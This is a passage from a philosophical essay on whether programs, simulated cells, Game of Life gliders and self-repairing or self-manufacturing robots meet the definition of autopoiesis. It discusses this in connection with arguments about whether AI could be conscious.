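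They also consider the objection that a data centre has a metabolism because it consumes energy. They reply that this confuses the data centre with the algorithm it runs, and that cutting the power doesn't kill the hardware, whereas an organism begins to decay as soon as its metabolism stops. The objection does fail, but for the simpler reason that consuming energy isn't the same as making one's own parts. Decay on losing energy isn't a reliable test of self-production either, since a red blood cell decays without energy and a frozen embryo doesn't.

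Their point about boundaries is stronger, but the choice of boundary isn't always arbitrary. When the failure of one GPU stops 32,000 others, the training job plainly depends on all of them. But those GPUs need one another only to do the job, not to exist. Engineers also choose which GPUs belong to the job, whereas a bacterium makes its own membrane.

### A limit of principle or of engineering

A silicon system that built and maintained itself would meet Bekkers and Ciaunica's criterion, though they would call it a new form of life and not a machine in the usual sense. They write that AI "happens, at present, not to meet" their criterion, but they also conclude that no foreseeable AI technology can be conscious. This conclusion is partly a forecast about engineering that depends on how hard it would be for computers to make their own parts.

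Making computer hardware that produces itself would be very hard. A cell builds nearly all its proteins, including those in its ribosomes, with one kind of machine, the ribosome, which is a few hundred-thousandths of a millimetre across. A chip plant makes chips, but it doesn't make the lenses, pumps and purified gases it needs to do so. The most advanced machines for printing patterns on chips have roughly 100,000 parts each. A data centre that produced itself would need a chip plant, factories for everything the chip plant used, and factories for everything those factories used in turn.

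Self-producing computer hardware nevertheless looks possible in principle. The world's industries already make chips, the machines that make chips and the parts of those machines. This takes a great deal of human labour, and how much of it machines could take over is an engineering question. Companies also have little reason to build a complete production loop in one place, since one chip plant can supply many data centres. The lack of a self-producing computer today is therefore weak evidence that nobody could build one.

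Even if a machine could produce itself, there might be an obstacle in principle to its program doing the same. A data centre with its own chip plant could still run ordinary software, which its operators could copy to another data centre. The data centre and the plant would produce themselves, but it wouldn't follow that the program did. Simply tying the program more closely to its hardware wouldn't help either. Seth describes how Adrian Thompson optimized the configurations of reprogrammable chips and found that some worked only because of the particular chip's physical layout, and others only at certain room temperatures. You couldn't freely move those configurations to other hardware, but the hardware still came from a factory.

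## Programs that rebuild their parts while the hardware stays

A program's parts can make one another even if the processor running it does nothing to help make its own replacement. Schwitzgebel suggests that the hardware might be a self-producing system's environment. This suggestion is more promising for such a program than it was for a pair of voltages in a memory cell, because a programmer can define parts that form, combine and decay. If those parts produce one another, it may not matter that the chip was made in a factory, since a fish doesn't have to make the sea to count as self-producing.

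The idea of programs that rebuild their parts dates from the start of autopoiesis theory. The 1974 paper by Varela, Maturana and Uribe included a computer model, which they offered as a minimal case of autopoiesis.

### A cell made of links

The model's world is a flat grid of squares. A square is either empty or holds one particle, which can be a substrate (S), a catalyst (K) or a link (L). At the start nearly every square holds substrate, the raw material. The particles wander at random from square to square, and three kinds of event can happen to them:

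Production: K + 2S → K + L

Bonding: L + L → L–L

Decay: L → 2S

In production, a catalyst turns two nearby substrate particles into one link, which leaves a hole where the second particle was. The catalyst doesn't change. A link can bond with at most two others, so links form chains, and a chain can close into a ring. Any link can fall apart into two substrate particles, whether or not it has bonded.

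In *Is Metabolism Necessary?* (1998), the philosopher Margaret Boden describes a 1977 version by Milan Zeleny that had about twenty rules. Links could bond only at some distance from a catalyst, so a ring tended to form around it. Substrate, the raw material, could pass through bonded links, but catalysts and free links could not, so the ring worked like a membrane that kept the catalyst and its products inside.

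Suppose a closed ring surrounds one catalyst. Substrate drifts in, and the catalyst turns it into links, which move around inside because they can't pass through the ring. When a link in the ring decays, it leaves a gap. A free link can then bump into the gap and bond with the two broken ends, closing the ring again. The program has no explicit rule for rings or repairs. If no free link arrives in time, the catalyst may drift out through the gap, and new links will no longer form where they could repair the ring.

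The model imitates a cell fairly well. Its links keep decaying, and its own activity replaces them. It makes the parts of its own boundary, and the boundary helps keep production going. However, no rule produces a catalyst, the model's closest equivalent to an enzyme, so the programmer has to put it there at the start.

In *Some remarks on autocatalysis and autopoiesis*, the engineer Barry McMullin (2000) roughly characterizes autopoiesis as collective autocatalysis plus spatial individuation. Collective autocatalysis means that the chemicals in a set speed up one another's production. Spatial individuation means that the network itself makes whatever confines it, so that two networks of the same kind can exist side by side as two individuals. The 1974 cell has spatial individuation, since two rings would have separate interiors. Strictly, it lacks collective autocatalysis, because nothing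 in it makes the catalyst. But a modeller could add a rule for making catalysts, so this gap in the model doesn't show a limit on what programs can do.

### The rule that the paper left out

While trying to reconstruct the model, McMullin (1997) examined the algorithm in detail and reported significant discrepancies between the published description and the published results. McMullin and Varela (1997) then built a new version and found that the model needed a rule the original paper had never mentioned. They discovered the rule in unpublished source code for an early version of the program.

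McMullin and Varela call the missing rule chain-based bond inhibition. It stops free links from bonding while they are next to links that already belong to a chain. Without it, the links made inside a ring soon bond with one another and stop moving, so hardly any are free to fill a gap. With the rule in place, their model produced cells that formed spontaneously and persisted.

I don't think this means that the programmers had been keeping the cell alive all along, because real cells also depend on laws they had no part in making. A bacterium's membrane holds together largely because water molecules attract one another, and it would fall apart if that attraction were much weaker.

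Unlike a chemist, a modeller whose simulated cells keep dying can change the laws that govern them. So a successful simulation shows that self-production is possible under some set of laws, which may be quite unlike ours and may have taken a lot of adjusting to find.

### A glider and a block

The Game of Life has much simpler laws, which the mathematician John Conway devised without autopoiesis in mind. Martin Gardner (1970) introduced the game to the public in *The Game of Life, Part I*. It takes place on a grid of cells, each either on or off. At every step the computer applies the same rule to all of them. A cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and otherwise goes off. A cell that is off comes on if exactly three of its neighbours are on.

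A block is a two-by-two square of on-cells. Each has three neighbours that are on, so it stays on. No cell outside the block has more than two, so none turns on. The same four cells stay on for ever unless something disturbs them.

A glider has five on-cells. Here they are over four steps, with # for on and a dot for off:

```
step 0    step 1    step 2    step 3    step 4
.#..      ....      ....      ....      ....
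..#.      #.#.      ..#.      .#..      ..#.
###.      .##.      #.#.      ..##      ...#
....      .#..      .##.      .##.      .###
```

At step 4 the glider has its original shape again, one cell further along the diagonal. Two cells come on and two go off at every step, so five are always on. Half of the newly lit cells stay on for one step and the other half for four. After eight steps, the glider has replaced all five cells that were on at the start.

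The cells of the grid stay where they are. The glider is a pattern that passes from some cells to others, much as a wave passes through water.

### Beer's case for the glider

Randall Beer has analysed gliders as autopoietic systems for more than twenty years, starting with *Autopoiesis and cognition in the game of life* (2004). He treats the update rule as the physics of a small universe and derives a kind of chemistry from it, with on-cells and off-cells as the components. Each application of the rule is a reaction that takes the states of a cell and its neighbours and produces the cell's next state.

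Some reactions produce the ingredients of later ones, so the reactions form networks. In a glider, the on-cells at each step, together with the off-cells around them, produce the arrangement at the next step. The network closes because after four steps it re-creates the starting arrangement. Beer divides autopoiesis into self-production and self-individuation and argues that a glider satisfies an interpretation of each.

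In *An Investigation into the Origin of Autopoiesis*, Beer gives the glider a boundary by counting off-cells as part of it. The glider then has five on-cells and seventeen off-cells, which are all the off-cells that touch an on-cell. If the wrong one comes on, the glider breaks up. But these off-cells are a poor substitute for a membrane, because they look exactly like the empty grid beyond them and don't keep anything out.

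Gliders also arise without a designer. Beer filled grids of 100 by 100 cells at random, with each cell having a probability p of being on. Since a glider can take 16 forms, the expected number of gliders per cell at the start is

16p⁵(1 − p)¹⁷

This is highest when p is 5/22, or about 0.23, which gives roughly one glider for every 8,000 cells. Nearly all of these vanish at the first step because of something next to them. The rule then creates many more. For a wide range of starting probabilities, their number peaks at around step 60 and declines over the next few thousand steps.

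A glider keeps itself going only if its surroundings leave it alone. Beer's *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* identifies which disturbances destroy a glider and which it survives. The 1974 cell withstands disturbance better because it can repair a broken membrane.

Like Maturana and Varela, Beer reserves "living" for autopoietic systems in the physical world, so he doesn't conclude that gliders are alive. His gliders are a model simple enough that someone can work out every process in it, which nobody can do for a bacterium.

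A pattern that is autopoietic in this way can still do a job for something else. *Autopoiesis meets mechanistic computation* presents a proof-of-concept program that examines a simple logic circuit built in the Game of Life and identifies the patterns that are autopoietic, the ones that compute, and any that do both. A self-producing glider in a circuit wouldn't make the circuit itself self-producing.

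### What counts as a component on a fixed grid

In *Foundational Principles of Autopoietic Theory Applied to the ‘Game of Life’*, McMullin (1993) asked an online forum on autopoiesis what the structure, organization and boundary of a block and a glider were, and whether either was autopoietic. He asked the same about a blinker, a row of three on-cells that switches between horizontal and vertical. He did not give his own views, and wondered whether the questions had definite answers.

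I think they do, once we have decided what the components are. If the components are the cells of the grid, a glider produces nothing, because every cell was there from the beginning. If they are on-states, each lasting from when a cell turns on until it turns off, a glider makes two and loses two at every step, while a block makes none.

An even finer division would count a cell being on at step 7 and the same cell being on at step 8 as different components. Then even a block remakes all its components at every step, since the computer works out each cell's next state afresh. The computer scientist Alan Dorin takes a similar view in *Computer Based Life* (1996). He points out that the Game of Life has no law of conservation of matter, so nothing there persists unless the rule renews it. He concludes that any stable, recognizable pattern in the game "cannot fail to be autopoietic".

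That conclusion is a reason to reject this way of counting. If everything that lasts is autopoietic, the word no longer separates self-producing things from things that merely stay put. A stone's molecules also stay where they are because of forces from the molecules around them a moment earlier, but nobody thinks a stone produces itself. Dorin's standard for production is generally loose, since he also counts a whirlwind as autopoietic. Counting on-states is more useful because it separates a glider from a block in roughly the way Maturana and Varela separate a cell from a crystal.

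A glider has no lasting part like an enzyme, because none of its cells stays on for more than four steps. The update rule fills that role instead, and no pattern can alter it. Rosen would ask what makes the rule, and a programmer makes it.

It is fair to ask whether an organism makes its own enzymes, but perhaps not whether it makes the laws of chemistry, since no organism does. Within the Game of Life, the rule is more like a law than an enzyme, because it applies everywhere on the grid, whether or not a glider is nearby, and it cannot run out as an organism's supply of an enzyme can. The comparison with a law is weaker for the machine running the game, where the rule depends on transistors that can fail and have to be manufactured.

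### Ordinary programs

Unlike gliders and simulated cells, most software does not rebuild its own parts. A program that sorts a list of names, for example, leaves its own instructions unchanged, so Dorin classes it as allopoietic, along with clocks.

Copying itself does not make a program autopoietic either. In Tierra, a simulated world by the ecologist Tom Ray, short strings of code copy themselves, compete for computer memory and evolve. Dorin denies that these strings are autopoietic even within the simulated world. A string stays the same while it exists, and when it copies itself it makes another string without maintaining the first.

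A program could go further than this by continually overwriting each of its instructions with a fresh copy, including the instructions that do the copying. If we count instructions as components, it would be making its own working parts. But it would not make its own boundary, because the operating system assigns memory to each program, just as a reaction in a flask does not make the flask. The program would also need some way to mark off its own area, as the links in the 1974 model do.

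Today's AI programs don't work like this. A chatbot's answers depend on numbers learned in training, which normally stay fixed while people use it. Training changes these numbers, but it does so through a procedure written by engineers. Someone who accepts virtual self-production therefore has no reason yet to attribute it to a chatbot.

### Minary

Connor and Defant (2026), in *The Minary Primitive of Computational Autopoiesis*, present a system called Minary as a candidate for the first formally provable autopoietic building block for software. They class artificial neural networks as allopoietic because an external objective shapes them.

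Minary contains a fixed number of "perspectives", which are like judges. Each has a fixed competency, between 0 and 1, for each topic. At every step, Minary chooses some topics at random, along with a signal for each. A judge responds with the signal minus its competency, plus an adjustment based on its past. Minary then compares the judge's average response with the average for the whole group, and moves the adjustment a little towards the difference.

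Two judges have competencies of 0.9 and 0.5 on a single topic, and their adjustments start at zero. If the signal is 0.6, their responses are −0.3 and 0.1, and the group's average is −0.1. The average is 0.2 above the first judge's response and 0.2 below the second's. If the signal is 0.8 instead, the responses are −0.1 and 0.3, and the differences are again 0.2 and −0.2. Both judges receive the same signal, so it cancels out of the differences. Over many steps, the adjustments settle at 0.1 and −0.1.

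Connor and Defant prove that, in general, the probabilities of the adjustments settle into a single stable pattern whatever the starting values, and that the average values depend only on the competencies and on how many topics are active at a time. From this they argue that Minary is closed in its organization, because it responds to the signals but they can't affect what it learns.

The theorem is about convergence, however, and a system can converge without producing its own parts, as hot tea does when it settles at a stable temperature. In Minary, only the adjustments change. The judges, their competencies and the rule for updating the adjustments stay as the designers set them. Nothing in the system makes or replaces a judge, and nothing forms a boundary. Minary may well be useful for combining uncertain judgements, but the 1974 model comes much closer to the definition of autopoiesis,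 even though nobody has proved that it meets it.

### Boden's three senses of metabolism

Even if a simulated cell produces its own parts, it might still lack something that living cells have. Boden thinks it lacks metabolism, and she distinguishes three senses of the word.

In the weakest sense, a thing metabolizes if it depends on energy to exist and persist. Virtual creatures pass this test, as Ray and his fellow researcher Christopher Langton were quick to point out, since they vanish when someone unplugs the computer. (One could add that a saved copy on a drive survives, though it doesn't do anything until someone runs it.)

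In Boden's next sense, the creature has its own store of energy, uses it for its activities, and stops when it runs out. Grey Walter's mechanical tortoises of around 1950 met this condition. These small robots moved about the floor and interrupted what they were doing to recharge their batteries. In the strongest sense, which is the biologist's, an organism also uses energy to build and maintain its own body.

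Many virtual creatures have something that looks like an energy budget. In the 1990s computer game *Creatures*, players looked after small animals called norns, each with a simulated brain of about 1,000 neurons and a simulated biochemistry that drew on 255 chemicals. A norn that didn't eat would run short of glucose. But the glucose was only a number in the computer's memory, and lowering it didn't deprive the norn of electricity the way a draining battery deprives the tortoise. So at most a virtual creature has metabolism in the first two senses, and Boden allows it only the first.

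Boden thinks no virtual creature has metabolism in the strongest sense, because that requires matter. An organism has to take in materials and turn them into a body, against a constant tendency to fall apart. She concludes that life in a purely virtual world is impossible, but she doesn't rule out artificial life made of real chemicals, even unfamiliar ones.

Boden's argument is strong if we accept that life requires a material body. Someone like Langton, who hoped to separate the essence of life from any particular medium, would not accept this. Boden replies that biology gives us no reason to drop metabolism from our idea of life, and that the only reason to drop it is the assumption that life is abstract. She seems right about how biologists use the word "life". But her reply doesn't settle whether a simulated cell produces itself, because she accepts that the cell in Zeleny's model is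 autopoietic, though not in physical space.

### Simulation and realization

The standard objection to virtual self-production is that simulating a process isn't the same as carrying it out. On this view, a program that models a membrane doesn't produce one, just as even a detailed model of an oven doesn't bake bread.

The usual reply is that computers are physical too. Dorin reports a version from the computer scientist Bruce MacLennan, who regards a computer as a machine for manipulating matter, in the form of electrons. On this view, a link in the 1974 model is a real pattern of charge in a memory chip. If you removed it, the program would put different charges elsewhere in the chip, and the ring might stay broken.

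I think this reply succeeds against anyone who says nothing is really there. Dorin goes too far when he says that the components of a program don't interact causally. The stored state of one cell in the Game of Life helps determine the stored states of its neighbours at the next step, and this is as causal as anything else in a computer. Simulated links only need to hold together a simulated ring, whereas bread from a simulated oven is useless to us because we need bread that exists outside the computer.

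But, as Dorin notes, whether the physical process that runs the simulation is itself autopoietic is a separate question. That process differs from a cell. Suppose a program stores a grid 1,000 cells wide, row by row, with one cell at each memory address. The cell to the right of a given cell is at the next address, but the one below it is 1,000 addresses away. So a simulated ring that encloses a catalyst on the screen may be scattered across memory, where it encloses nothing. The ring keeps the simulated catalyst in because the program checks for the ring before moving the catalyst.

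Dorin considers a machine that would avoid this, a grid built from separate devices, one for each cell, with wires between neighbours. A pattern on this grid would occupy the space it appears to occupy. He thinks the pattern would still not be autopoietic in physical space, because the manufacturer would have arranged the devices and wires, and the pattern would have no influence over that arrangement.

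The devices bring about every change in the pattern, so they are less like the space a bacterium lives in than like its enzymes, which it makes for itself. A defender of Schwitzgebel's suggestion will answer that the devices are the pattern's environment, and that no living thing makes the space it lives in, but the objection to the two voltages applies to this answer too.

Much the same is true of ordinary software. An enzyme's effects depend on its own shape and chemical properties. A simulated catalyst is a few bits that the processor reads before it follows the programmer's instructions for catalysts. If the programmer changed those instructions, the same bits could stand for a link instead. This is the best reason I know for denying that simulated parts produce one another in physical space. The processor produces them, although they influence what it does.

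### Physical space or any space

Maturana and Varela define autopoiesis with reference to the space in which the components exist, without specifying what kind of space it must be. They add the word "physical" when they define life. In the passage Boden quotes, autopoiesis in physical space makes a system living. They can therefore call the 1974 cell autopoietic but not alive, as Boden says they did.

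Bich and Arnellos require components to behave towards one another as molecules do, but this doesn't settle the matter either. Simulated links appear to meet the requirement, unless the components must be able to behave this way themselves rather than being moved about by a program.

The argument against conscious computers needs the physical version. If production can take place in any space where components interact, premise 2 is false, because a system could produce itself without rebuilding any physical part. Computers could then meet the requirement in premise 1 with the hardware they have now. A glider running in a chatbot's memory wouldn't be enough, because only the glider would be producing itself. The parts that compute the chatbot's answers would have to produce one another. That might be a strange and inefficient way to write a chatbot, but there is no obvious reason it couldn't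 be done.

If production must instead be physical, premise 2 stands, and no program on persistent hardware can meet that requirement, however often its simulated parts replace one another. But anyone who takes this view has to explain why physical production would matter to consciousness. That life requires it is not enough without some reason to think that consciousness requires life. The two sides can agree about what happens inside the computer. The links in the 1974 model repair their ring, a glider keeps replacing its on-cells, and neither process makes a transistor.

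## Machines that replace or manufacture their own parts

A program can't make a transistor, but a robot with the right tools perhaps could, and robots can already replace worn parts. A robot that replaced its own parts might still not count as producing itself, because fitting a part is less than making one. It may also matter how often the robot replaces parts and how much of itself it replaces, since a car that changed only its own wiper blades once a year would not be much like a cell.

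### A robot that orders spare parts

In *Minimal Autopoiesis in an AI System*, Schwitzgebel imagines a solar-powered robot that walks towards the light when its charge is low. Electromagnets hold its modules together, so without power it would fall apart. When it detects a fault in its left leg, for example, it orders a new part. It scans the part on delivery, rejects it if it is incompatible, and otherwise releases the damaged part and attaches the new one. It can even replace a processor, because it has three and can run on two while it waits. The robot finds cracks in its plastic shell using sensors underneath that detect light, and replaces the damaged pieces.

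Schwitzgebel sees no obstacle in principle to building this robot with standard engineering, and he calls it minimally autopoietic. He writes that it "continually generates, in a sense, its own material components". A critic will ask in what sense the robot generates components that are delivered to it by post.

Schwitzgebel replies that people depend on deliveries too. The human body can't make certain vitamins and amino acids, and some people order them online. He adds that the robot could do a little manufacturing, such as assembling a leg that arrives in three pieces.

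Schwitzgebel sees no need for production to be continuous, but for anyone who does, he offers a version of the robot that works in acidic surroundings. The acid keeps eating away the shell's coating, and fine tubes keep renewing it with lacquer from a refillable bag. The robot also differs from a person in maintaining itself at only one level, whereas a person's cells and organs maintain themselves too. Schwitzgebel doubts that this difference matters.

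He seems right about timing and levels. Rat neurons take months to replace some of the proteins in their nuclear pores, so self-production can't require a system to replace everything quickly. It also can't require a system to contain smaller self-producing systems, because a bacterium, a standard example of self-production, contains none. The supply of finished parts is a more serious problem.

### Repair and production

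According to Bich and Arnellos, *Life After Ashby* uses a robot that repairs itself when damaged as an example of an autopoietic system that stays as it is until disturbed. They reply that the robot isn't autopoietic at all.

One of their reasons is that the robot's damage comes from outside, while a cell's components decay and change by themselves. This isn't very convincing, because a robot's bearings wear out even if nothing ever hits it.

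Their other, better reason is that production, in Maturana and Varela's sense, covers more than "reparation or even replacement". Components must also be used to make other components, and must break down in ways that supply energy for other processes. The robot's new leg does neither, since it is supplied ready-made, carries the robot for a while and is then thrown away.

They also suggest checking whether a system has organizational closure by trying to trace each component's production within it. We can trace an enzyme's production within the cell, but the robot's leg comes from a warehouse. If the robot made the leg by joining three pieces, we could trace its production one step further within the robot, but the pieces would still come from warehouses.

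Bekkers and Ciaunica say that a strictly autopoietic system produces its components "from raw matter", so a robot that fits itself with pre-fabricated parts doesn't qualify.

But it is unclear how raw the matter has to be. Maturana and Varela's definition doesn't mention raw matter, and no cell starts from scratch. A ribosome joins amino acids, which in a person may have come ready-made from food. Schwitzgebel could fairly ask why this counts as production when joining three pieces of leg doesn't.

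Montévil and Mossio's idea of dependence suggests an answer, because it concerns where a part gets the features it needs to work. An enzyme works because of the shape its chain of amino acids folds into, and the same amino acids floating separately in water wouldn't speed up the reaction. So the cell produces the feature that makes the enzyme useful. A processor, by contrast, already has its circuits before it is plugged in.

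A reasonable way to distinguish raw material from a finished component is to ask whether it could already do its job when it arrived. A leg assembled from three pieces falls in between, since none of the pieces could carry the robot alone, but the motors could already turn and the joints could already bend. The lacquer is a better example of production, because it protects nothing in its bag and becomes a protective coating only when the robot spreads it and it sets. The robot therefore makes a small part of its own boundary, though it uses factory-made tubes to do so.

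### Robots that absorb other robots

In *Robot metabolism*, Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues (2025) built robots that can take in parts from their surroundings. Each robot consists of modules called Truss Links, which are bars that weigh 280 grams and can stretch from 28 to 43 centimetres. Each link contains two motors, a small controller, a Wi-Fi antenna and batteries. A magnet at each end turns freely to line up with the magnets of other links, and the link detaches by pulling the magnet back inside its shell. A single link can only crawl forwards or backwards.

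Wyder and colleagues call a process robot metabolism if it meets two conditions:

1. The robot grows using only its own abilities, with no physical help except from other robots made of the same components.
2. It receives nothing from outside except energy and material in the form of robots or robot parts, and no new types of component.

These conditions rule out a factory that assembles robots, but they allow finished parts, which is what Bekkers and Ciaunica object to.

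In the main experiment, six separate links formed a triangle and a three-pointed star, which then joined to make a flat diamond with a tail. The diamond crawled off a ledge, leaned against an obstacle and folded itself into a tetrahedron, a pyramid with a triangular base. The tetrahedron then picked up a seventh link and used it as a walking stick.

Folding was difficult. Over 37 attempts, the team adjusted the obstacle and flattened the carpet while the operator learned to steer. After the last adjustment, they got their first tetrahedron on the sixth attempt. They also found that a tetrahedron with a walking stick could help others form by reaching down through a slot and lifting the flat pieces like a crane. They spent 61 trials finding a good set-up for this, and it then worked three times out of ten.

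The walking stick made the tetrahedron 66.5 per cent faster down a 10-degree slope by shortening each cycle of movement from 36 seconds to 16. With the stick, the robot covered less ground per cycle, about 0.20 of its body length instead of 0.27, and its speed varied much more because it tended to turn sideways.

The experiment closest to Schwitzgebel's robot involved replacing the walking stick. Truss Links are programmed to let go when their batteries run low, which the team compares to programmed cell death. The robot first attached itself to a spare link. The team then triggered the old link's shutdown, and that link dropped off and rolled down the slope. The robot toppled over twice to get into position, picked up the spare, and was using it as a walking stick a little over six minutes into the run.

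In another test, robots crawled off a 30-centimetre ledge and broke apart on landing. The team shows a successful recovery for each of three shapes, but other attempts failed, and in some of those, links rolled away down the ramp. The robots only re-formed broken connections, since no link had stopped working.

A person controlled the robots with a keyboard in every physical experiment, sometimes by starting a pre-programmed sequence of movements. The links had no cameras for determining their positions. People built each link from parts that cost more than $200.

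Wyder and colleagues ran 2,000 simulations of up to 20 minutes each, with random commands, to see what the links might do without an operator. The diamond with a tail formed in 44.3 per cent of the runs, partly because its links started in convenient places, but the tetrahedron never formed. They argue that it would have formed eventually, and that the links could therefore grow even if they acted at random. This is probably true given unlimited time, but it might take much longer than a battery lasts.

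The experiments do show that a robot can shed a part and fit another without outside machinery. Wyder and colleagues describe this as consuming material, and they compare their small set of modules to the 20 or so amino acids from which organisms build proteins. But a Truss Link, unlike an amino acid, can already crawl on its own. When an animal eats another animal, it breaks down the food and builds something different from it, whereas these robots attach the other robot whole. Joining together in this way is useful, as it is for ants that hold on to one another to make a bridge, but it doesn't produce new modules.

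### Von Neumann's constructor

The mathematician John von Neumann wanted to know whether a machine could build a copy of itself. In the middle of the twentieth century, he imagined a machine with an arm and a tape of instructions, surrounded by a "sea" of spare parts. The machine picks up a part and checks whether it is the one the tape specifies. If it isn't, the machine throws it back and tries another. It joins the right parts together until it has built a second machine.

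There is an old argument that this can't work. To copy itself, the machine seems to need a complete description of itself. But the description is part of the machine, so it would have to contain a description of itself, and so on for ever. Von Neumann avoided this by making the machine use the tape in two ways. If M is the machine without its tape, and T is a tape that describes M, then copying has two stages:

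Build: M + T → M + T + M′

Copy: M + T + M′ → M + T + M′ + T′

In the first stage, the machine follows the instructions on its tape, T, to build M′, a second machine with a blank tape. In the second stage, it copies T onto the blank tape without following the instructions, then switches M′ on. Because the machine copies T directly, T doesn't need to contain a description of itself. A cell similarly reads its DNA to make proteins and copies it when it divides.

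Von Neumann's result removes one reason for thinking that machines couldn't produce themselves. Making a copy isn't the same as self-production, but a machine that can build every part of its copy could presumably build spares for itself.

Von Neumann's argument doesn't show that his machine would make its own parts, because the sea of parts around it supplies them finished. Freitas and Gilbreath (1982), in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, illustrate how much this matters with a robot that could copy itself very easily, because it only has to insert a fuse into another robot to complete it. Von Neumann recognized the problem, but he also saw that it would be useless to go to the opposite extreme and specify where every atom goes, which even DNA doesn't do.

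Engineers have built machines that resemble the robot with the fuse. *RepRap* (Jones, Haufe and colleagues, 2011) mentions a robot from 2003 that could assemble a copy of itself in 135 seconds. It worked from ready-made subsystems, so most of the difficult work had been done before it started.

### A factory on the Moon

In the summer of 1980, a NASA study, whose report was edited by Freitas and Gilbreath, proposed landing a 100-ton "seed" factory on the Moon. The factory would use only local materials to grow, make useful products and eventually build more factories. Freitas (1981) thought existing automation technology made it feasible to design such a system.

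The main difficulty was closure, the study's term for a factory's ability to supply itself with all the materials, parts and assembly techniques it needs. This resembles Rosen's closure to efficient causation, but engineers must also consider quantity and speed. Freitas and Merkle (2004) explain in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that a factory must be able to make every kind of part, make enough of each, and make them fast enough. A factory that needs ten bearings a day but can make only nine will eventually stop.

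Filling each gap in closure requires another machine, whose own parts may create new gaps. The NASA team therefore proposed going through the design repeatedly, adding machines until no gaps remained and then removing any that weren't needed. The factory also needed energy and control, which Freitas and Merkle treat as separate kinds of closure. A lunar factory that made all its own parts but was controlled by computers on Earth would have incomplete information closure.

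How close could such a factory get? Freitas and Merkle report that preliminary studies of manufacturing in space found closure of 90 to 96 per cent to be attainable. Those studies were about particular systems that were not meant to copy themselves, so the figure is not an estimate of how much of itself the lunar factory could make. It does show why engineers might settle for less than 100 per cent. If a system makes a share *c* of its mass from local material, then each ton of imported parts is enough for

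1 ÷ (1 − *c*) tons of finished equipment.

If a factory can make 90 per cent of its own parts by mass, known as 90 per cent closure, each ton of imported parts is enough for 10 tons of machinery. At 96 per cent closure, it is enough for 25 tons. This would save a great deal of money on sending equipment to the Moon.

Engineers sometimes use the term "vitamin parts" for the parts that a machine can't make for itself and must import. These might include ball bearings and precision instruments, but microchips are the most common suggestion. By Freitas and Merkle's rough calculation, a machine for making chips weighs about 35,000 times as much as the chips it contains, so it is much easier to send a few chips to the Moon than a machine that makes them.

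Freitas and Merkle think complete closure is possible, and they cite the factories of the United States, which together can evidently produce more factories. They consider the objection that these factories depend on people, who have to reproduce. One of their replies is that a manufacturing economy that produces all its own structure replicates itself, whoever controls it. That definition may be sensible for an engineer, but it excludes the workers the economy relies on, so it doesn't show that the machines would produce themselves if the workers left.

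They also mention the River Rouge complex near Detroit, which Ford started building in 1918. It took in iron ore, coal and rubber, made its own steel, glass and tyres, and came close to 100 per cent closure in the manufacture of cars. But the cars it made did not produce the factory in turn.

### Printers that make printer parts

People have built a more modest machine, RepRap, a 3D printer that lays down melted plastic in thin layers. Its inventor, Adrian Bowyer, designed it to print many of its own parts. Jones and colleagues estimate that people made about 4,500 RepRaps in the first two and a half years.

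A self-manufacturing machine makes some or all of its own parts from raw materials, while a self-assembling machine puts parts together into a copy of itself. The RepRap printer is self-manufacturing because it makes its own plastic parts, but a person has to assemble them and add threaded rods, belts, motors and electronics bought from shops. A Truss Link robot does almost the reverse, since it joins parts but doesn't make any.

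Sells's doctoral thesis, *Towards a Self-Manufacturing Rapid Prototyping Machine*, describes using a RepRap to print a set of its own parts and assembling them into a second printer, which then made one of its own parts. This counts as production by the standard that distinguishes an enzyme from a processor, because a printed bracket can hold a motor in place, which a reel of plastic can't do.

RepRap says on one page of its website that the printer makes 50 per cent of its own parts, not counting nuts and bolts, but elsewhere gives the figure as 70 per cent. Neither version of the machine makes its electronic chips. The percentage also depends on how one counts the parts. Leaving out nuts and bolts raises it, and so would printing a bracket as two pieces.

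Jones and colleagues don't think it matters much that the printer needs human help. They quote the novelist Samuel Butler, who pointed out that nobody says red clover lacks a reproductive system just because it needs a bee. In their analogy, people are the bee, and the useful things the printer makes for them are the nectar.

The comparison works for assembly, since clover depends on the bee to bring things together. But clover grows its own leaves, while the printer's motors and chips come from factories. People also haven't been very reliable in the bee's role. Hackaday's *Getting It Right by Getting It Wrong* (2016) reports that only a tiny proportion of owners print another printer, because a mass-produced one is cheaper. This is bad for RepRap's spread but is little evidence about whether a machine could make its own parts.

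### What organisms get from outside

Schwitzgebel is right that organisms don't make everything they need. Adult humans need 20 kinds of amino acid to build proteins but can't make nine of them. They also can't make vitamin C, although Freitas and Merkle note that most other vertebrates can. Jones and colleagues observe that nearly every species relies on others in some way, except for a few microbes that live on little more than minerals. If self-production meant making everything from minerals and air, very few things would count as self-producing, and no animals would.

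The minimal cell that researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute announced in 2016 depends especially heavily on its surroundings. They removed as many genes as they could from a bacterium that already had few, leaving 473. The cell lacks the genes to make many of the small molecules it uses, so it has to absorb fatty molecules, amino acids and the building blocks of DNA and RNA from a rich broth. But it still makes its own proteins, DNA and RNA. A large share of its remaining genes are for this work, including those for the ribosomes that build its proteins and the enzymes that copy its DNA.

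The minimal cell gets from its broth mostly material that can't yet do the job it will do in the cell. An amino acid in the broth doesn't copy DNA, for example, but the cell can build it into an enzyme that does. It's also fair to say that the cell imports small things and makes the large ones itself, but size can't be what matters. A robot that bought tiny transistors and wired them into a large processor would be importing small things too, and the transistors would already work as switches.

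Vitamins fit this description less well. Vitamin C helps the enzymes that strengthen collagen, the protein that holds skin and gums together, and it works in the form we eat it, as a finished part. Schwitzgebel's comparison with vitamins is therefore better than his comparison with amino acids, and the engineers' term "vitamin parts" is a good one.

A few animals import much more elaborate components. Some sea slugs eat algae but keep the chloroplasts, the structures that capture light, working inside their own cells for weeks or months. Others eat relatives of jellyfish and reuse their stinging capsules for defence. A hermit crab lives in a shell that a snail made. All these animals use prefabricated parts, but they are still alive and still produce themselves.

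So using finished parts from outside can't by itself disqualify a robot. Bekkers and Ciaunica's objection would have to be that a robot gets too many of its parts this way, or the wrong ones. That is plausible for Schwitzgebel's robot, which builds little more than a coat of lacquer, whereas the sea slug that borrows chloroplasts builds its own muscles, nerves and enzymes.

### A robot that makes 90 per cent of itself

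Suppose that a better robot weighs 100 kilograms. It mines ore and makes its own frame, casing, gears, motors and cutting tools, which account for 90 kilograms, or 90 per cent of its mass. The other 10 kilograms are batteries, sensors and three processors, all of which come from outside. The three processors together weigh 200 grams.

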